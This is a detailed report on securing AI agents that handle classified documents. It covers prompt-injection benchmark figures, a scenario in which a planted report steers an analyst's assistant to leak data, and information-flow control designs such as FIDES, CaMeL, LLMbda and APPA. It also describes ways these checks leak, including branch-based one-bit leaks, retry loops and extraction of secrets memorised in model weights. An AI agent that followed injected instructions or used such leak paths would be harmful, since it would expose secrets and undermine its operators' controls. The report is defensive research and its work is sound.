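Published success rates vary widely, largely because the tests differ in how many tries the attacker gets and whether the attacker can adapt to the model. In one large public competition that allowed both repeated tries and adaptation, 464 participants made 272,000 attempts on 13 models (Dziemian et al., 2026, *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*). About 3% succeeded, with rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If the attempts were spread evenly over the models, even the 0.5% rate means about a hundred successful attacks.

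Attackers are much more likely to succeed if they can try repeatedly. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports results from a late-2025 benchmark by the security company Gray Swan. Strong attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. The rate reached 92% for some rival models.

The newest detailed figures are in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) of 1 September for Claude Fable 5.1 and its restricted twin, Mythos 5.1. Gray Swan tested Fable 5.1 on 37 scenarios with 1,804 attacks from its competitions. At least one attack succeeded 0.1% of the time with one attempt, 0.7% with ten and 1.0% with fifteen. Claude Fable 5, the previous version, failed 6.5% of the time at fifteen attempts on the same test, so the improvement was more than sixfold. (Fable 5.1 is itself no longer the latest. By 11 November,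 Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, was reviewing its successor.)

However, Gray Swan chose these attacks in advance because they worked on many models, and nobody revised them after seeing how Fable 5.1 responded. Anthropic leaves out models that the competitors had targeted, because attacks tailored to a model tend to make it score worse. This makes the ranking fairer, but it also means the 1.0% applies to an attacker who hasn't studied the model.

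Some earlier results for Claude come from tests against adaptive attackers. In late 2025, Anthropic tested Opus 4.5 as a browser agent against an attack program that had 100 attempts in each environment. In February 2026, VentureBeat reported rates for attack attempts on Opus 4.6 as a programming agent and as an agent that operates a computer through its screen, which Anthropic lists among its tests against adaptive attackers.

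| Model and task | Attacks adapted | Attempts | Success without special safeguards | Success with them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, browser (late 2025) | Yes | 100 per environment | 8.0% of attempts | 1.4% of attempts |
| Opus 4.6, screen (February 2026) | Yes | 1 | 17.8% | Not given |
| Opus 4.6, screen (February 2026) | Yes | 200 | 78.6% | 57.1% |
| Opus 4.6, programming (February 2026) | Yes | 200 | 0% | Not given |
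| Fable 5.1, mixed (September 2026) | No | 1 | 0.1% | Not given |
| Fable 5.1, mixed (September 2026) | No | 15 | 1.0% | Not given |

The rows don't form a single trend because the browser figures give the share of all attempts that succeeded, while the others give the chance that at least one attempt did. The screen-control attempts were also far from independent. If each had a separate 17.8% chance of success, at least one of ten would succeed 86% of the time, yet 200 attempts reached only 78.6%. Every attempt must have failed in some scenarios, while in others one succeeded quickly, so an attacker who can choose the task has better odds than the average. Screen control was still the weakest area for Fable 5.1, at 4.1% after fifteen attempts, compared with 0.3% for programming and none for other tools.

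Even on one benchmark, the result depends on how new the attacks are. The Decoder reported an attack success rate of 2.0% against Claude Opus 5 after fifteen attempts. In the September card, after Gray Swan had added nine scenarios and 670 attacks, the rate for the same model was 4.8%. The testers had also begun to let a safety filter pass some requests to an older model, but Anthropic found that this didn't weaken resistance to the attacks, so the added scenarios and attacks are the likelier cause of the increase.

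The Decoder reports that Opus 5, running in Anthropic's own software, resisted attack in all 129 browser scenarios. By the rule of three (3/n), its true failure rate could still be as high as about 2%, even if real attackers used the same kinds of scenario.

The newest models are also harder for automated attackers to fool. *Climbing the Hill* (2026) describes two programs that learn to write injections by trial and error. Neither found an attack that worked against leading models, so they had no successes to learn from. The paper adds that OpenAI's internal attacker, GPT-Red, reportedly did succeed against such models, so the two programs' failure is weak evidence that a well-funded intelligence service would fail.

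Extra safeguards help, but attackers can adapt to those too. Anthropic now scans incoming text for injections and separately blocks dangerous actions, and it argues that an attack would have to defeat both. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* cites work in which attackers defeated layered defenses of this kind by preparing a separate attack for each layer.

For a classified network, which model is used matters at least as much as how far the best model has improved. The Department of War has stopped using Anthropic's products. In the September test, the strongest model from any other company, Gemini 3.7 Flash, failed 9.2% of the time after fifteen attempts, and most of the others failed between 24% and 53% of the time. Gray Swan tested those models through their public services, and government versions may have different safeguards.

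Even at the best figure, an attack that reaches enough assistants will probably succeed somewhere. Anthropic notes that an attacker can send one email to a thousand inboxes. If a planted report reached the assistants of 5,000 analysts and each had a 0.1% chance of following its instructions, five on average would do so. The benchmark may also understate the risk of leaks, because its scenarios involve drastic harms, such as stealing private data, destroying files or moving money, which a model may have learned to treat with suspicion. Saving a summary in a colleague's folder, by contrast, is routine office work that becomes a leak only because of the labels on the text and the folder.

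## Tracking labels through an agent's work

The planted report H could make Ben's assistant save a summary of B in the Iraq team's folder only because the software kept no record that the assistant had read B. Information-flow control keeps such a record. The software labels every piece of data an agent handles, works out a label for everything the agent writes, and checks that label before any tool acts. A hostile document can still change the model's tool calls, but the check doesn't depend on the model.

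### Labels inside the agent's loop

An agent's model can only request actions, such as sending Ben a message. Ordinary software carries out these requests, so it can block any of them.

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, build on this in FIDES, a design from Microsoft. In its simplest form, the software does the following:

1. It labels the user's request, normally as public and trusted.
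2. When a tool returns data, it labels the data according to its source.
3. It adds the data to the context and gives the context the combined label of everything in it.
4. It gives whatever the model writes next the label of the whole context, because nobody can tell which parts the model used.
5. When the model requests a tool, it compares the labels on the request with the tool's policy and runs the tool only if they pass.

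Each label has a confidentiality part and an integrity part. The confidentiality part can be a set of permitted readers. When an agent combines two documents, only people permitted to read both may read the result, as in the all-recipients rule from Bhatt and colleagues. The integrity part records whether an untrusted person could have written any of the data, so the result is untrusted if even one source is.

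Costa and colleagues describe two basic policies. A trust policy lets a tool with real consequences run only if the context is trusted. A reader policy lets a tool send data only if every recipient is allowed to read it. In Ben's session with A, B and H, the reader policy blocks the save to the Iraq team's folder because Ana can open the folder but is not allowed to read B. If everyone with access to the folder were allowed to read B, the reader policy would let the save through. The trust policy would still block it because an outsider wrote H, but it would also block a save that Ben had asked for.

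### Ana's agent reads C

Suppose D is a public shipping notice. Ana asks her agent to prepare a briefing on the port and then send Ben a short note about D. The agent reads D, A and C in that order.

| Document read | Label of the context afterwards | May the agent write to Ben? |
|---|---|---|
| D | Unclassified | Yes |
| A | Secret/Iraq | Yes |
| C | Top Secret/Iraq | No |

The software blocks the note even if every fact in it comes from D, because C may have influenced which facts the model picked or how it phrased them. The software would have allowed the note if the agent had written to Ben before opening C.

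Reading more documents can't undo the block. Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues (2026), in *APPA*, prove this for a system that tracks permitted readers. If R₀ is the set of people who may read the context at the start, and R₁ to Rₙ are the readers of the documents the agent opens, then the people who may read the context at the end are

R₀ ∩ R₁ ∩ … ∩ Rₙ

Each new document leaves this set unchanged or makes it smaller, so a long session produces the same label creep as Weissman's high-water mark.

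The check also has to cover data that a tool is about to read. Suppose the office has a tool that fetches a report and emails it in one step. If Ana's agent uses it to send C to Ben at the start of a session, the context is still Unclassified, so a check on the context alone will pass. To avoid this, Kravchenko and colleagues' software computes the label that the call would produce, counting the data the tool will read. After the call, it checks the data that came back, in case the tool returned something that wasn't in its description.

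### A planner and a quarantined model

An agent can keep its label low by handling a document without reading it. In 2023 Willison proposed splitting the work between two models. A planner chooses which tools to use but never reads untrusted text. A quarantined model reads the text and answers questions about it but has no tools. Hostile text can make the quarantined model answer wrongly, but can't make it send an email.

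FIDES connects the two models with variables, which are named boxes that hold data outside the planner's context. When a tool returns something whose label would raise the label of the context, the software puts it in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. The planner can then do three things with the variable:

- It can pass the variable to a tool. The software fills in the contents and checks their label at that moment.
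- It can have the quarantined model answer a question about the contents. The answer goes into a new variable, which takes the combined label of everything used.
- It can open the variable. The contents enter its context, and the label of the context rises.

With this arrangement, Ana's agent can read D and A, which brings its context to Secret/Iraq, and then request C, which goes into a variable. The quarantined model summarises C, and the planner has a tool save the summary in Ana's Top Secret folder. Neither C nor the summary enters the planner's context, so the context stays at Secret/Iraq and the planner can still write to Ben.

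This example uses variables to hide secrets, but in their tests Costa and colleagues created variables only for untrusted data. Their results therefore don't show how well an agent works when it has to handle secrets without seeing them.

CaMeL (Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) makes a stricter split. Its planner turns the user's request into a complete program before any tool runs, and an interpreter then runs the program. The program can contain branches, but the planner never sees the results and can't revise its plan. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with FIDES, whose planner can open a variable partway through and change its plan, but doing so results in a higher label.

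CaMeL also attaches more detailed records to each value, showing where it came from and who may receive it, and gives each tool its own policy. Girrens and Wang (2026) note in *SPA* that such policies can express more than a simple comparison of labels can, but that security then depends on every policy being written correctly.

FIDES also lets the planner receive very short answers. For example, the planner can query the quarantined model about whether an email contains a meeting request and accept only yes or no. One bit is too little to carry a hostile instruction, so a policy can treat the answer as trusted. But a one-bit answer can still reveal a secret, since whether the port is closed may be the most sensitive fact in C.

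### Decisions that depend on a secret

Suppose Ana tells her agent to send Ben a note about the public notice if, according to C, the port has closed. The quarantined model writes the note from D alone, so the variable holding the note is labeled Unclassified. The planner reads in C that the port has closed and passes the variable to the messaging tool. The reader policy allows the message because its text is labeled Unclassified. The note contains no text from C, but the agent sends it only because the port has closed.

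FIDES doesn't promise to prevent this. Costa and colleagues prove a weaker property than noninterference, called explicit secrecy. Let x and y be two starting states that differ only in data Ben may not read. Let g be the effect of the particular steps that the agent takes from x. Explicit secrecy requires that

g(x) and g(y) look the same to Ben

Noninterference compares what the agent would actually do from x and from y. In the example, x is the state in which C reports a closed port, and from there the agent opens C and sends the note. Running those same steps from y, where the port is open, sends the same note, so explicit secrecy holds. But if the agent chose its own steps from y, it would send nothing, so noninterference fails.

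Costa and colleagues chose the weaker property because they consider noninterference too restrictive for agents. They say it would require forbidding nearly every tool that writes at a low label once the agent has read something at a high one. That may be impractical for a company, but classified offices ordinarily prohibit such writing to a lower level. Such an office could adopt a stricter policy that also checks the label of the decision to send.

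Sending or withholding one note reveals at most one bit, but a hostile instruction could make an agent do this repeatedly.

Even software that tries to track decisions can miss some. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, found that CaMeL follows the branch a program takes but overlooks the one it doesn't take. Applied to Ana's office, the flaw would work like this:

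1. The program sets two flags, "send" and "wait", to yes. Both are Unclassified.
2. If C says the port is closed, it sets "wait" to no, and the software raises that flag's label to Top Secret/Iraq.
3. If "wait" is yes, it sets "send" to no.
4. If "send" is yes, it emails Ben.

If the port is closed, the program skips step 3, so "send" stays yes and Unclassified, and the email passes every check. If the port is open, step 3 changes "send" to no and Ben gets no email, so he learns the port's status either way.

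### A noninterference proof for agents

In February 2026, Garby and colleagues released LLMbda, a small programming language for agents, with a proof that its programs satisfy a form of noninterference. A program can prompt a model, copy or clear the conversation, and run code that the model writes. Every value and conversation carries a label. If a decision that depends on a secret would change a conversation with a lower label, the software stops the program.

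Stopping the program can itself reveal something, since it may stop for one secret and not for another. The theorem allows this leak and rules out the rest. Let μ(r) be the probability that Ben sees result r when C says the port is open, and ν(r) the probability when C says it is closed. Each set of probabilities may add up to less than 1, because some runs never finish. The theorem states that there is a third set of numbers, ω, adding up to at most 1, such that for every r

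μ(r) ≤ ω(r) and ν(r) ≤ ω(r)

If every run finishes, μ and ν each add up to 1, so both must equal ω and therefore each other. Ben then sees exactly the same probabilities whatever C says. Otherwise, the difference between them has a limit:

½ Σ |μ(r) − ν(r)| ≤ ½ (unfinished share under μ + unfinished share under ν)

If the software stops 2% of runs when the port is open and 4% when it is closed, the left side can be at most 3%.

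To prove the theorem, Garby and colleagues describe an imaginary version of the machine that skips any computation whose label rises above what Ben may see and returns a blank instead. This version never uses the secret, so the probabilities of its results don't depend on C. It also produces each result at least as often as the real machine does, because skipping a computation can't make a run hang. The proof can therefore use its probabilities as ω.

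The theorem holds for any model, however badly it behaves, because code that the model writes runs under the label of the conversation that produced it. Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, has verified every step. The software that calls the model is also written in Lean, and the theorems are about that software. Most security proofs are about a separate description of the software, and errors can make that description differ from the program that people run.

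A leak through stopped runs is small only if an attacker can't repeat it. Garby and colleagues point out that CaMeL uses ordinary code, which doesn't track labels, to rerun failed programs. A hostile program could get itself blocked whenever one bit of a secret is 1, then use each rerun to reveal another bit.

### What the theorems assume

Both theorems depend on conditions outside the model.

| Condition | FIDES (explicit secrecy) | LLMbda (noninterference) |
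|---|---|---|
| Labels on the original data | Must be correct | Must be correct |
| Tools | Must do only what their descriptions state | Must be part of the program and check labels before sensitive actions |
| The model's replies | Always the same for the same context | May be random, but must depend only on the conversation |
| Leaks through decisions | Not covered | Covered |
| Leaks through stopped runs | Not covered | Limited, but not prevented |
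| Leaks through timing | Not covered | Not covered |

Neither theorem protects C if someone has labelled it too low. The condition on tools is also hard to meet. If a messaging tool keeps a log that Ben can open, he can read a copy of every message there, because the label check protects only the messages themselves. LLMbda's current model places all the data sources inside the program. Garby and colleagues list this as a limitation because real agents use outside databases and services.

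The condition on replies rules out a model service that carries anything over from one user's conversation to another's. Both theorems also take the model's weights as given, so they don't cover secrets the model learned in training, and neither does the original definition of noninterference.

### The cost in completed tasks

Most of the measurements come from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents carry out office, travel, banking and messaging tasks while some of the emails and files they read contain hostile instructions. The table shows the share of tasks completed when there was no attack, and the attacks that succeeded with label checks on.

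| System and model | Tasks | Completed without label checks | Completed with them | Successful attacks with checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic agent, GPT-4o | All four areas | 84% | 42% | 0 |
| FIDES, GPT-4o | All four areas | 61% | 50% | 0 |
| CaMeL, GPT-5.2 | Banking | 67% | 38% | 0 of 231 |
| SPA, GPT-5.4 nano | All four areas | 53% | 29% | 0 of 949 |
| LLMbda's agent, GPT-5.2 | Banking | Checks always on | 75% | 2 of 432 |

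The rows can't be used to rank the systems, because the models, tasks and averaging methods differ. The FIDES figures leave out a few attacks that AgentDojo counted as successes but Costa and colleagues inspected and judged harmless. The CaMeL figures come from reruns by Garby and colleagues, and some of the runs under attack didn't finish.

The perfect or near-perfect security test results are less impressive than they look. Kravchenko and colleagues left AgentDojo out of their own tests because leading models now resist its attacks without any defence. The better reason to trust these systems is that their checks still apply when an attack fools the model.

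The loss of useful work is large, and most of it seems to come from the integrity labels. In the SPA tests, the label check stopped about 53% of runs, typically because the agent tried to use data from an untrusted source in an action that required trusted data. Many of the banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the trust policy forbids.

The tests provide much less evidence about how protecting secrets affects an agent's ability to complete tasks. Kolluri and colleagues, who use the same policies as the FIDES tests, let a tool send data if either the context is trusted or every recipient may read the data. An agent that has read only trusted sources can therefore send private data to anyone, on the assumption that the user intended it. Ana's intention doesn't authorise her to send C to Ben, so a classified office would have to check every time that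 all recipients may read the data, and its agents would probably complete fewer tasks.

LLMbda's agent lost less than the others for two reasons. It tests its program on artificial data until the program works, so failed attempts don't raise the label of the real run. Its planner is also allowed to endorse chosen data, or declare it trusted. Without endorsement, completion fell from 75% to 63% with the model Qwen3.7-plus and from 65% to 54% with MiMo-v2.5.

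### Ways to slow label creep

An agent can avoid some blocks by planning around them. In FIDES, the planner has no information about the policies and may open a variable unnecessarily. Kolluri and colleagues built Prudentia, which gives the planner the label of its context and the policy of each tool. Before opening a variable, the planner has to explain why this is necessary and list the actions it will take afterwards. Ana's agent could then plan to write to Ben before opening C.

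With the o3-mini model, Prudentia completed 59.1% of AgentDojo tasks without asking a person for approval, compared with 50.1% for FIDES. With o4-mini, Prudentia needed about 19 approvals over the whole benchmark, compared with 37 for FIDES, but completed fewer tasks (73.2% against 75.7%). Fewer requests may make each approval more reliable, because people who face constant requests start to approve them without reading.

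SPA checks the whole plan before any tool runs. The planner writes the plan once, in a small language with six kinds of step, and the software works out the label each result would have. A step inside a branch takes the label of the condition as well as the labels of its own data, whether or not the agent would later take that branch. If Ana's plan says to write to Ben only when C reports a closed port, the software rejects it, because the decision to send is labelled Top Secret/Iraq. The rejection depends on the labels in the plan and not on what C reports, so it doesn't reveal whether the port is closed. SPA also never returns the rejection to the planner for another attempt, which removes the kind of retry loop that weakened CaMeL.

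SPA stores results with their labels for use in later sessions. On Tuesday, the planner sees a description of what Monday's session stored, but the contents stay hidden until the plan runs and retrieves them with their original label. This keeps secrets labeled between sessions without making everything in the new session Top Secret. When Girrens and Wang split the AgentDojo tasks over several requests, the agent reused an available earlier result in 89.9% of cases with label checks on. Including cases in which the earlier step had failed to store anything lowers the figure to 73.4%. Ana's office would also need labels on the descriptions, because the planner sees Monday's questions while it writes Tuesday's plan, and one of them may have been Top Secret.

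APPA lets an agent read something in a temporary branch. The branch begins with a copy of the context and its label, because a branch with a fresh label could leak secrets the agent had already read. Suppose Ana's agent is at Secret/Iraq and opens a branch to read C. The branch's label rises to Top Secret/Iraq, but the main session's stays at Secret/Iraq. If the agent discards the branch, the main session can still write to Ben. If the branch returns an ordinary result, the main session takes on that result's label. Discarding a branch doesn't undo actions taken in it, such as sending a message.

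When APPA blocks an action, it also looks for permitted ways to continue, such as completing a missing step, removing sensitive details with an approved tool, or asking for approval. Kravchenko and colleagues tested it on 44 task designs with three models and recorded no successful attacks in 1,320 runs. Agents completed between 64% and 91% of tasks. In the tests of office work with GPT-5.6 Luna, agents completed 88% of tasks, compared with 35% without the suggested ways to continue and 56.5% without branches.

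APPA scored far higher than FIDES in the same tests, but this is weak evidence against FIDES. Kravchenko and colleagues wrote the FIDES policies themselves, using Microsoft's software, and those policies left out several rules that the office tasks tested.

In another approach, which Costa and colleagues cite from Siddiqui and colleagues, software estimates which parts of the context influenced a reply and has the model rewrite it from those parts alone. For Ana's note, the software would pick D, and the model would rewrite the note at Unclassified. The model would not see C during the rewrite, but the software's choice of D could still depend on C.

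### Downgrades as the weak point

Branches and variables help only while the secret stays out of what Ben receives. Sometimes Ana needs to tell him something that comes from C, so someone has to lower its label. No theorem can show that this is safe, because whether the new label is right depends on what the text reveals.

LLMbda's theorems make this limit precise. The language has an operation for endorsing data that changes only the integrity half of a label, and Garby and colleagues prove that no amount of endorsing can therefore leak a secret. They note that swapping the two halves would give an operation that lowers confidentiality. The same theorem would then protect integrity but would not guarantee confidentiality.

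Both successful attacks on LLMbda's agent relied on an endorsement. The user had asked the agent to pay a bill according to a text file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. The agent's program endorsed the contents, declaring them trusted, and paid the attacker. A careless downgrade would fail in the same way, since every later check would accept the new label.

Kolluri and colleagues let a person endorse untrusted data but deliberately left out an equivalent for confidentiality. They think whether it is right to release something private depends too much on the situation, so a person should approve each action separately. In APPA, similarly, the software fixes the exact message and recipient, and an approval covers only that call. It doesn't change the session's label.

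This is close to how a classified office already works. An official could read Ana's note to Ben and release only that text, while the rest of her session stayed at Top Secret/Iraq. But APPA also allows a set of rules or another model to act as the approver. A limit set in advance restricts what each approver may allow, but a mistaken approval within that limit still releases the data.

A design from September 2026 gives the decision to a model in ordinary use. Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026), in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, present FlowSeal, which protects a person's private records when other people send requests to that person's agent. It works in these steps:

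1. The software labels the private records with their owner and the people who may receive them.
2. It notes which of these records the agent has read.
3. It stops every outgoing message and every change to a shared document, and looks up the recipient.
4. It lets the text through to trusted recipients and blocks it for known bad ones.
5. For anyone else, a separate model compares the text with the records and returns one word, "SAFE" or "BLOCKED".

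Shim and colleagues prove that a private record can reach an unauthorised person only if this checking model wrongly answers "SAFE". The agent therefore can't avoid the checker, which is useful because someone might otherwise persuade the agent to treat a disclosure as routine work. But the proof doesn't cover how often the checker is right.

They measured this by replacing the checker with fixed answers. The leak figures in the table are the share of sensitive items disclosed when someone disguised a request for private data as collaborative work. The completed-task figures are for harmless requests.

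| Checking model | Sensitive items leaked | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Working normally | 0.5% | 72.4% |
| Always answers "BLOCKED" | 1.3% | 0% |
| Always answers "SAFE" | 24.9% | 79.4% |

When the checker blocked everything, the agent completed no tasks, so its usefulness in these tests depended entirely on releases a model approved. The 1.3% leakage is odd, since nothing should have leaked in that case. It may come from mistakes by the model that scored the leaks, or from a route the software didn't intercept.

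FlowSeal leaked between 0% and 3.3% of the sensitive items across all the attacks tested. Most of its failures involved paraphrases or sensitive values inside longer sentences. Shim and colleagues also expect it to struggle if an attacker splits one fact across several messages that each look harmless. They leave prompt injection to other defences, so the results don't cover an agent that has read a document like H.

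FlowSeal also withheld information it should have shared. In tests where the owner would have agreed to a request, it delivered the information 33% of the time, compared with 61–86% for the defences that relied on instructions to the model. The agent often did not ask the owner for permission.

In Ana's office, the checker would have the same limits as any output filter that compares answers with C, and each "SAFE" would be a downgrade that no official had approved. After a "BLOCKED", the agent can rewrite the text and try again, and each attempt gives the checker another chance to make a mistake. The checker could still help an official by rejecting obvious leaks first.

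### Use on classified systems

None of these papers reports a classified deployment, and their tests either used invented data or were small trials on commercial services. The Department of War announced its agreements for classified networks without explaining whether the assistants there track labels. The ideas have reached commercial software, since Microsoft's toolkit for building agents includes the FIDES mechanisms, but this doesn't show that any government uses them on secret documents.

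Levels and compartments would be easy to add to FIDES, LLMbda and SPA, which all accept any set of labels with a proper rule for combining them. The rule for combining Secret/Iraq and Secret/China qualifies. An office could also use lists of permitted readers as labels, so that the same software enforces need-to-know.

Integrity labels would be harder to use. Much of what an analyst reads comes from foreign newspapers, intercepted messages and informants, and an adversary may have written any of it. If the office marked all this material untrusted and applied the trust policy to every action, its agents could do little beyond answering questions. The office could instead apply the reader policy to every action and the trust policy only to actions that are hard to undo. H could still make Ben's assistant save a misleading summary, but only where everyone with access is allowed to read the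 documents it draws on.

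## Models trained on classified material

A retrieval filter can keep document C out of Ben's context because C is a separate document. If a developer trains the model on C, information from C becomes part of the weights, which the software uses to answer everyone. The US Department of War has considered training models on classified material.

### The Pentagon's plan

In March 2026, MIT Technology Review reported that the Defense Department was discussing plans to let companies such as OpenAI and xAI train military versions of their models on classified data. Models on classified networks could already read secret documents placed in their context. Training would build surveillance reports and battlefield assessments into the weights, which The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data* calls a significant leap. Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly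 plans to train AI models* says such a model might give better answers about a situation that resembles a past one the public never heard about.

Companies would train a copy of their model in an accredited data centre. The department would keep ownership of the data, and company staff would see it only in rare cases and with a clearance. Before using classified data, the department would test the method on unclassified material such as commercial satellite images.

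These precautions mainly protect the data from outsiders. Aalok Mehta, who used to lead AI policy work at Google and OpenAI, warned that if everyone inside the department used the same trained model, it could give people information above their clearance. Emily Harding's "Catch-22" includes the same danger of giving an assistant too much information. Brian Raymond told German that compartments would stop working if every analyst's assistant had learned all of an agency's secrets. An analyst covering Iraq could then ask for the real names of the agency's sources in some part of Asia.

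As of early December 2026, there appeared to be no public report that training on classified data had begun. In September, Vincent described the models on GenAI.mil as "government-tuned", but that platform is for unclassified work, so the description is not evidence that the plan has gone ahead.

Retrieval can supply a model with secret facts without training. However, *DOMBA* (Segal, Shabtai and Elovici, 2025) argues that retrieval may not be enough to give the model an organisation's terminology or writing style. Bhatt and colleagues add that a trained model needs less text in its context, which makes each answer cheaper.

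### How researchers measure memorization

Training adjusts the weights to make each next fragment of the training text more likely. Some memorization, the storage of training text in a form that someone can later draw out, is therefore a normal result of training. Researchers have several ways to measure it:

- In an extraction test, they have the model generate a lot of text and count the training secrets that appear in it.
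- In a ranking test, they hide a name in a training sentence and check whether the model gives the real name a higher probability than the alternatives.
- In a membership test, they try to tell from the model's probabilities whether a particular document was in the training data.
- In a canary test, they add a random phrase to the training data and later compare its probability with those of other random phrases.

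Segal and colleagues trained a small model on reviews of 50 films, with a random seven-word phrase planted 30 times in each film's reviews. A canary score of s means that a fraction 2⁻ˢ of phrases of the same length are more likely than the planted one. The median score was 28, or about one phrase in 270 million.

A model can pass one test and fail another. In *Tokenized Key-Gated Adapter Routing*, Shaaban and Elmahallawy (2026) trained five small models on European Court of Human Rights cases. The table shows the results without any protection.

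| Model | Ranked the right name first among 50 | Personal details recovered by extraction |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 29.4% | 6.8% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 22.7% | 8.6% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 65.8% | 0.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 46.0% | 8.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 52.6% | 5.9% |

Gemma reproduced none of the personal details in the extraction test, but it ranked the right name first more often than any other model did. A random choice would be right 2% of the time. An office that tested only whether the model recited its training text would have judged it safe. Ben needs only the model's ranking of the two possible answers to find out whether a port is open or closed.

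### What raises the risk

Models are more likely to reproduce text that appears many times in the training data. Bhatt and colleagues cite studies in which memorization also grew with model and dataset size. Giving an adapter more trainable weights has a similar effect. When Shaaban and Elmahallawy quadrupled the size of their adapter, the rate of correct names in the ranking test rose from 20% to 35%. An attacker can also recover more by generating more text. They recovered three personal details from 500 generated texts and 46 from 15,000.

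Training on a classified archive would combine several of these risks. The main facts of a compartment recur in hundreds of reports, and deleting duplicate documents doesn't remove different reports of the same fact. The model can also leak information without reciting it word for word. Bhatt and colleagues point out that a model trained on confidential personnel policies may reveal them in a paraphrase.

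Many extraction studies assume access to the model's weights or probabilities, which commercial services usually hide. *Practical Secrets Extraction Against Black-Box LLMs* (Zhao, Jiang and colleagues, September 2026) describes a method that needs only the model's replies. The researchers looked for API keys, the passwords that programs use to connect to online services, which developers often leave in public code by mistake. The method recovered keys from three commercial systems, including Anthropic's Claude Code and at least one from OpenAI. In controlled tests, it outperformed earlier methods by up to 57%.

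Ben would also have only the replies, so hiding a model's internal numbers from users is weak protection. But API keys are an unusually convenient target because each provider's keys have a known length and format, which helps an attacker discard invented ones. A sentence about a port has no such format, so Ben couldn't easily tell a memorized report from a plausible invention. A foreign intelligence service might be able to check the sentence against other sources.

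### Why weights carry no labels

Suppose one weight starts at 0.50. Training on A raises it by 0.02, training on C then raises it by 0.03, and training on B then lowers it by 0.01. The weight ends at 0.54, and that number doesn't show how much came from C. Even with a complete log of the changes, subtracting 0.03 would not remove C's influence, because the change from B depended on weights that C had already altered.

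A large model has billions of such weights, and each answer depends on nearly all of them. Zhang and colleagues consider it nearly impossible to separate the knowledge covered by one permission from a model's general abilities without making the model worse. A classification label can apply only to the weights as a whole, not to individual facts in them.

A model trained on all four documents is therefore labelled Top Secret/Iraq, China, and neither Ana nor Ben may use it. Every answer it gives has the same label, even a corrected spelling. This is the most extreme form of label creep, because a new session uses the same weights and so has the same label.

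Filtering the model's output and training it to refuse certain users both leave what it learned from C in the weights. If Ana later loses access to the Iraq compartment, the office can delete her saved notes, but it has to take away or replace the whole model to remove what the model learned from A and C.

### Differential privacy protects records, not compartments

Differential privacy limits how much any single record can affect the trained model. Let M be a training method that includes some randomness, and let D and D′ be two sets of training data that differ in one record. The method is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every set O of possible trained models,

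Pr[M(D) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ O] + δ

If ε and δ were both zero, the record would have no effect on the model, which is noninterference for that record. In practice, developers cap each record's effect on the weights and add random noise during training.

Shaaban and Elmahallawy trained one adapter with ε of about 8 and δ of 0.0002. Since e⁸ is about 3,000, this guarantee allows some results to be that many times more likely with a record in the training data than without it. The measured protection was much better. Their membership test scored 0.50, no better than guessing, compared with 0.69 for the unprotected adapter.

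Protecting a compartment is much harder because it contains many records. Suppose the Iraq compartment has k reports, and someone removes them from the training data one at a time. Each removal can change a probability by a factor of e^ε. Leaving δ aside, the guarantee for the whole compartment is therefore

Pr[M(with the compartment) ∈ O] ≤ e^(kε) × Pr[M(without it) ∈ O]

| Reports in the compartment | Largest factor allowed when ε = 0.1 |
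|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 |
| 10 | 2.7 |
| 100 | 22,000 |
| 1,000 | about 10⁴³ |

With 1,000 reports, the guarantee rules out almost nothing, and the δ term also grows. To protect the whole compartment as strongly as a single report, developers would need an ε of 0.0001. Bhatt and colleagues judge that the required noise would make the model impractical.

A weak guarantee doesn't prove that the model leaks, but the facts repeated most often in a compartment get the least protection. If hundreds of reports mention that a port has closed, they all push the weights in a similar direction, while the random noise partly cancels out. A model trained with differential privacy can learn only because of this effect.

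Differential privacy also applies equally to all readers. The office wants the model to use the Iraq compartment when Ana asks a question but not when an outsider does. Noise that hides the compartment from the outsider also hides it from Ana. In *Permissioned LLMs*, Jayaraman, Marathe and colleagues (2025) reject such methods for access control because they consider any protection based on probabilities insufficient.

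### Training only on what every user may read

Bhatt and colleagues avoid having to predict what the weights will reveal. Under their rule, a person may use a trained model only if that person may read every document in its training data. This applies to training the same principle as their all-recipients rule for retrieval. If T is the set of training documents and P(u) is the set that user u may read, then u may use the model only if

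T ⊆ P(u)

Even if the model recites its entire training data, users see only documents they could have opened themselves, provided that the access lists are correct and the original model was trained only on public data. This guarantee doesn't cover facts that are secret only in combination. A model trained on E, F and G could still infer the unit's flight for a user who may read all three.

With one model for everyone, the organisation could use only the documents that everyone may read. A separate model for each person would cost too much. Bhatt and colleagues therefore look for a group of people and a group of documents such that everyone in the first may read everything in the second. Mathematicians call this a biclique. The preferred biclique has the largest product of people and documents, but finding it exactly can take far too long in a large organisation. They use a shortcut instead:

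1. Take the access list of one document as a candidate group of people.
2. Find all the documents that everyone in the group may read.
3. Add anyone else who may read all of those documents.
4. Repeat for every different access list, drop groups with too few people or documents, and choose the largest product.

For Ana, Ben and the four documents, the steps give:

| Starting list | People | Documents they may all read | Product |
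|---|---|---|---|
| A or D | Ana, Ben | A, D | 2 × 2 = 4 |
| B | Ben | A, B, D | 1 × 3 = 3 |
| C | Ana | A, C, D | 1 × 3 = 3 |

The method trains one model on A and D for both analysts to use, leaving out B and C. This is safe, but the model can't help Ana with her most sensitive work or Ben with China.

In a larger organisation, multiplying the number of users by the number of documents they share can favour documents of little value. A group of 5,000 employees who can all read 100 canteen notices scores 500,000, while 40 analysts who share 10,000 intelligence reports score only 400,000. An administrator can avoid this by naming the intended users first, so that the software only has to select the documents they may all read. Microsoft offers a version of the method in Copilot Tuning, which trains models on a customer's own data.

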